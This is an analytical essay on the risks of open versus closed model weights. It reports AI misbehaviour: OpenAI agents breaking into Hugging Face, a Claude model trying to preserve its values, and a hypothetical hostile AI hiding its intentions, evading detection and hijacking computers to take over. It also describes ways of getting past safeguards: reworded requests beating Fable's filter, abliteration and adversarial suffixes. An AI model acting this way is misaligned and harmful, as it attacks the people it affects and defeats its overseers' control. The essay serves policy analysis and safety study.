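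Advanced AI takes enormous computing power, and somebody who downloads a model can use it but can't turn it into a much better one. Alexander and others who objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to publish its work imagined at the time that advanced AI would be a clever algorithm, so that anyone who got hold of it could become a leading developer.

He worries more about human misuse, both hacking and biological terrorism, but would put little political effort into preventing it. He argues that people hate to prepare for a disaster but are eager to react after one, so demanding action in advance is worthwhile only when waiting for the first incident would be too late. He expects hackers and would-be terrorists to cause small disasters before large ones. A superintelligent AI, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it could win, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, but without misjudging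 its chances. He therefore supports early action against AI takeover in general but stays neutral on open weights, which he values because they let people own their AI instead of borrowing it from a company.

The argument about the first future is weaker than it seems, because even if nobody can align a model, a company can monitor its closed model, limit access to it and switch it off. The company loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Open weights could therefore make a world of unaligned AI more dangerous even if closed models are the larger threat. In the second future, the outcome depends heavily on what people do with the six months. Alexander gives no reason for his claim that defenders would have the advantage afterwards, and this is the most important point on which he and Steven Byrnes disagree.

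### Byrnes's argument

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Byrnes doubts that a careful developer's aligned AGI could protect us from an unaligned one that a careless developer makes later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Byrnes starts from the expectation that somebody will eventually make a hostile AGI. The careful developer can explain its safe design to everybody else, but as the number of developers grows, it becomes nearly certain that at least one will ignore the advice. Open weights add to that number everyone who can retrain a model.

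**A hostile AI's chance of winning depends on how many of its attacks must succeed.** Defenders have to protect power grids, hospitals, water, nuclear warning systems and people's health all at once. If the AI has five independent methods of attack, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41%. The chance that all five work is 0.001%. One success may not be enough, because a pandemic or a long blackout could kill a great many people and still leave governments, armies and survivors who isolate themselves.

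The hostile AI also has to avoid detection every time, while defenders need to detect it only once. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, it has only an 8% chance of staying hidden for two years. This premise is therefore strong for a quick, decisive attack but weak for a takeover that needs a long build-up.

**Defenders obey laws and norms.** A hostile AI can steal money, hijack computers and threaten people, whereas an aligned AI has owners who are liable for what it does. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that a defensive AI effectively couldn't operate outside the law. If the only way to find a hidden AI were to search every data centre on Earth, including secret military ones, no company would authorise the search and no government could permit it everywhere.

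Aligned AIs could do much defensive work without breaking any law, such as repairing software, checking DNA orders, watching for new diseases and reporting suspicious payments. The law can also allow exceptional measures in an emergency. In 2021 an American court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners. Such an order works only within one country, and only after the authorities know what to look for.

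**People may not let good AIs act.** An aligned AI might honestly tell its developer that it could protect the world if it were allowed to improve itself and control the power grid's computers. The developer would probably refuse, with good reason, because a hostile AI would ask for the same thing. Byrnes expects cautious companies to use their AI for cancer research and other uncontroversial work while the danger grows elsewhere. Armies would be even slower to give an AI full access to their systems.

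A small version of Byrnes's worry came true when guardrails stopped closed models from helping Hugging Face investigate the July attack. Hugging Face solved the problem with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents running on GLM-5.2 worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Governments may hesitate too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. An altered open-weight model would make it harder to identify who was responsible, since anyone could have been running it.

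### One thousand aligned systems and one hostile one

Suppose 1,000 aligned systems and one hostile system have the same ability and computing power. Companies, hospitals and governments run the aligned ones. The hostile one is an altered copy of an open-weight model running on a rented server, and nobody knows it exists.

The aligned side has more computing power at first. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat us if they had greater numbers and resources, and the same reasoning should apply between AIs. The hostile system could try to catch up by hijacking machines. If it doubled its computing power every month while the aligned side's stayed constant, it would catch up after ten months. If it had a 20% chance of being discovered each month, it would have about an 11% chance of remaining undetected for that long.

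However, most of the 1,000 systems are writing software or answering customers. If only 1% of them work on defence, the hostile system faces ten opponents. It would overtake them within four months, with a 41% chance of still being hidden at that point. So people's willingness to assign aligned AIs to defence matters at least as much as how many aligned AIs exist.

A head start helps only with defences that can be completed before open-weight models catch up. Six months is long enough to find thousands of flaws in open-source software but, judging by Project Glasswing, not to repair most of them. The lead could also shrink. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* objects that popular forecasts leave out open models about a year behind the frontier, and suggests that those models could be much riskier if the leading developers slow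 down. Amodei has called for such a slowdown, which would give people more time to work on alignment but would also let open-weight models catch up unless their developers slowed down too.

If aligned AIs could improve themselves very quickly, even a short lead might become permanent, and the hostile system could appear too late to have any chance against them. Byrnes's third premise is relevant again here, because the aligned AIs' owners would have to allow this.

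The choice of weapon changes the result most.

| Weapon | What the aligned systems can do | Does outnumbering the attacker 1,000 to 1 help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Repair flaws beforehand and restore systems afterwards | Yes, if owners install the repairs |
| An engineered disease | Block materials, spot the outbreak, design vaccines | A lot before release, much less afterwards |
| False alarms meant to start a nuclear war | Secure the warning systems | Only if armies let them in |
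| Tiny machines that copy themselves and spread everywhere, if such things are possible | Stop anyone from building them | Perhaps not at all after release |

If the attacker has only software, it would probably lose even if the defenders had no head start, provided they put most of their systems to work. But if it has a weapon that nothing can stop after release, a million aligned systems would then be no more useful than 1,000. The defenders would have to prevent every attempt to release it, for as long as anybody has the weights. The outcome therefore depends on whether one small attacker can build such a weapon. Alexander's argument requires that it can't, and Byrnes's pessimism is hard to escape if it can.

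The models of December 2026 probably couldn't take over the world. They can't build a biological weapon by themselves, and even if a disease killed a large part of humanity, they would still have to take control from the survivors. Nobody knows whether AI far more capable than people could do it. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer found that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Disrupting the internet would do great damage to society and probably miss some copies. An AI built to hunt the rogue one is still speculative, and might itself get out of control.

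*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. The two papers are compatible, since we may be able to keep a hostile AI out of a power station even if we can't remove it from the internet. According to the essay, if such protection worked everywhere, even open-source AI would no longer threaten humanity's existence, whatever values somebody had trained into it. Solving alignment alone wouldn't achieve that, because somebody could still remove the alignment.

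## The dangers of keeping weights closed

Nobody can retrain a model without its weights, so keeping them secret would prevent most of the tampering described so far. It would also leave the developer, and any government that can give the developer orders, in sole control of the model. Supporters of open weights consider this control a danger in its own right. If they are right, a company that withholds its weights to prevent tampering creates a different risk by doing so.

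### Concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues, who in 2023 recommended keeping some future models closed, also took seriously the argument that closed models concentrate power. The developer of a closed model decides who can use it, what it refuses to do, whose values it learns and how much it costs. These decisions matter little while people use AI for minor tasks such as editing emails, but if AI ends up doing much of a country's work, a few companies will be deciding questions that voters, courts and professions decide now. Publishing the weights lets other people make different choices.

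In the extreme case, someone uses AI to seize power. A leader planning a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and sometimes they refuse. Obedient AI could replace many of them, and if only one company or ministry had such AI, nobody else would have a comparable means of resisting. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, calls concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access can reduce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more cautiously that open models may make people less reliant on a few rich companies.

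Developers of closed models already make some of these decisions. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, a restriction the company describes as standard in the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model downgrades or rejects some requests, partly to prevent such use and partly to keep foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their chips. The second reason may be a good one, but customers have no say in which requests Anthropic restricts. Someone running their own copy of Kimi K3 can ask it for help with any chip.

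The main objection is that a published model gives little power to people who can't afford to run it. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) finds that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power, because a few companies still own most of the computing power and data. In 2024, NTIA noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 high-end chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA doubted that open weights would do much to change the market for advanced models.

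Open weights spread control from a few developers to many more institutions, though not to everyone, because large models are expensive to run. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and it needs more memory for the conversations it is handling. Renting 40 such chips at $2 an hour each costs about $700,000 a year. A school can't pay that, but a university or a group of hospitals could, and compression might halve the price. A school can still choose between several companies that host the model, and leave one whose rules it dislikes.

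Open weights protect customers from an overbearing company much better than they protect citizens from a state or prevent a coup. A government with most of a country's chips could download any model its opponents could, and run thousands of copies of the best one for every copy they could run. A company could also share control while keeping its weights closed. For example, Seger and her colleagues discuss letting members of the public deliberate about how AI should behave.

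### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to word requests that got past Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

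The American government heard about this and acted within days. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

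On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back the next day. Fable now had a stricter filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic maintains that the danger was small because every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but about 100 security specialists also demanded within three days that the government reverse the order, according to The Next Web. If they were right, the order took very little away from attackers, who could have used another model, such as the Chinese Kimi, which the US government could not switch off.

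The cut-off alarmed politicians abroad. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British MP, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Those interests may differ from the interests of users abroad, such as a French hospital and its patients.

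A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have noticed the order. But the ability to switch a model off is also a safeguard. Suppose the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks all of a model's hacking skills. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually. Anthropic could have disabled the model for a few weeks while it built a better filter. If it had published the weights, it could not have done this, and everyone with a copy could have kept using the trick.

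Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, but it would help Americans more than foreigners. A British hospital, for example, can't vote in American elections and might struggle to challenge an order in an American court. The lawsuit Mayer Brown describes came from an Anthropic customer that happened to have employees in Canada.

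Hospitals could protect themselves without anyone publishing the most capable model. An open-weight model several months behind the frontier would often be a good enough fallback during a shutdown. This reduces the conflict between independence and safety but doesn't remove it, because the fallback models are becoming dangerous too. A fallback also wouldn't make Europe independent. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and a country with a downloaded model still needs a supply of chips and newer models.

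### Research that needs the weights

To learn how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to read and change the numbers inside it while it runs. They can't do this through a service that returns only text. This is why several findings that alignment researchers now take for granted came from open-weight models.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. Erasing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that made the models comply with requests they were trained to refuse. Many of the strings also worked on closed models whose weights the team could not access, so open weights helped reveal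 a weakness that closed models shared.

Hossain's comparison of tampering methods is another example. If developers alone had been able to run such tests, the public might still believe their claims about tamper resistance.

This research also helps attackers, since Arditi's discovery is the basis of abliteration. Much of it could be done without publishing the weights. A developer could let outside researchers inspect and alter a model on the developer's own computers, without letting them take a copy. Outside researchers have already worked on closed models. Redwood Research worked with Anthropic on the finding that a Claude model tried to preserve its values, and researchers discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the closed GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service.

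Vetted access lets the developer choose who gets in, what they may study and for how long, and better security can't fix that weakness. The July attack on Hugging Face involved an OpenAI prototype that would be very interesting to anyone studying loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to research. This is probably a sensible precaution with a model that broke into another company, but it means outsiders who doubt OpenAI's explanation can't repeat the experiment. With a published model, a critic can check a result years later without asking permission.

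Most of the findings above came from models far smaller than today's largest, so they are a strong argument for publishing small and older models but a weaker one for publishing each new frontier model. The case for publishing frontier models is stronger for research on faults that appear mainly at large scale. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments suggest that emergent misalignment may be one such fault, so a study limited to models small enough to run on a laptop could understate it.

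### When closed models refused to help a defender

Supporters of open weights often cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 9 and 13 July 2026. They usually say that closed models refused to help Hugging Face and a Chinese open model helped instead. Hugging Face's own account, published on 16 July, supports most of this.

Hugging Face first sent its records of the attack to leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Brookings, it used a version Nvidia had compressed to run faster. The investigators used the model to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

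The first account didn't name the closed models. A longer report from Hugging Face on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini, and said they had "refused a large part of that work". The open model helped investigate the attack, which is different from stopping it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

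Fable had returned on 1 July with the stricter filter that followed the government's order. Neither company has said whether that filter caused the refusals two weeks later, but a safeguard against misuse can also make defenders' work harder. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. People investigating a break-in send the kind of request that the filter blocks as a precaution.

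The natural remedy is a trusted-access programme, in which a developer checks who a defender is and then gives them a model with fewer filters. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber are both offered this way. Hugging Face could have enrolled before the attack, just as it now advises others to prepare an open model beforehand. If such programmes admitted every hospital and small software company that needed access, refusals would be only a weak reason to publish weights.

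Two difficulties would remain, and the first is confidentiality. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, whereas Hugging Face was glad that neither the attackers' data nor its own stolen credentials left its systems. The second is that a trusted defender can lose access overnight, as happened in June. A foreign electricity company that relied on Mythos to find flaws would, through no fault of its own, have gone without it for longer than an American one.

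GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking when it did this work. The episode is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they control, but it doesn't show that they need the most capable one. Hugging Face also makes its money from open models, and it signed a public letter supporting them eight days after its first account of the episode. But nobody has contradicted its description of the refusals, and the company was frank about the limits of what it had learned.

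### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3's arrival in July started a political argument in Washington. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models themselves.

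On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories ask the government to do three things:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared data, tools and tests for training AI
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

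They also want lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use, from unlawful copying of closed models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They expect a large community of researchers to make open models safer, as they believe happened with open-source software.

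The comparison with software is weaker than it seems, because a programmer can find and correct a flaw by reading open-source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A popular open-weight model can also be a single point of failure, because every copy has the same faults. The signatories' argument about hidden failures is stronger, since the developer of a closed model may be the only one able to investigate it.

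The letter's first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the three leading closed developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had not signed. On 25 July, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had joined. By the next day, Google had signed and the total had reached 50, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), which still listed Amazon and Anthropic as absent. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

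### Who profits from open and closed weights

Nearly every company in this dispute makes money from one side of it, and some from both.

| Company | Signed the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Sells chips to developers and to anyone who runs an open model |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Rents out computers for open models, but also owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Meta | 24 July | Weakens its rivals' subscription businesses by giving models away |
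| OpenAI | By 25 July | Sells access to closed models, but also published gpt-oss |
| Google | By 26 July | Sells access to closed models and rents out computers, and publishes the Gemma models |
| Amazon | Between 26 July and 3 August | Rents out computers and is a major investor in Anthropic |
| Anthropic | No | Sells access only to closed models |

Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. In an analysis for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the software and developers around them. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz signed too. They own shares in many startups that can't afford to train a large model, and restricting open weights would make those startups more expensive to run.

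OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations approaching $1 trillion. Investors will pay that much only if customers keep paying for closed models, and a free model that is almost as good threatens that revenue. 吕 took OpenAI's absence from the letter as a sign that it was protecting this business. OpenAI then signed almost at once, which suggests either that the explanation was wrong or that the company saw little to lose. The letter did not commit signatories to publish a model or pay for defences against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google still depend on selling closed models, as Anthropic does.

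These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI. The British and American government testers have supplied some evidence on hacking. No comparable body has measured how much harm closed weights cause through dependence or concentrated power, and the evidence for those harms is still mostly single episodes such as the June order.

### Why an American ban would not remove Chinese models

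A ban could take several forms. Each would change what law-abiding American companies do far more than what an attacker does.

| American measure | Effect on law-abiding companies | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid American developers to publish weights | They lose future American models such as Ergo | Can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Forbid American companies to use Chinese models | They switch to closed or American models | None, if the attacker ignores the law |
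| Order American websites and hosts to remove Chinese models | They have to find another source or stop | Must use a foreign site, a foreign host or a private copy |
| Impose sanctions on Chinese developers | They may lose updates and support | Existing copies keep working, though new models may come later |

Moonshot and Z.ai publish from China, where American law can't stop them, and people all over the world already have copies of their models. The third measure would inconvenience attackers the most, because Hugging Face and many large hosting companies are American, but it would mainly stop casual users. The fourth might slow Chinese developers down, as chip restrictions already do, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

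In June, Anthropic objected that the government had restricted an ability that other models also had, so only people who obeyed the rules lost it. The Next Web points out that this objection also applies to a ban on publishing American weights. The objection holds as long as Chinese open models are stronger. A ban would make more sense if American developers were publishing the most dangerous models, because it would then deny attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

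An agreement between the United States and China could achieve much more than either government acting alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that his proposed safety tests would work only if they were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible, because an epidemic would threaten China too. A US-China agreement would still not cover any model that is already public, or Mistral's models unless Europe joined.

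A purely American ban could leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face, which is based in New York, used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in. If the law had forbidden American companies to use Chinese models, Hugging Face would have been limited to the analysis that closed models would perform, unless it found a good enough American open-weight model.
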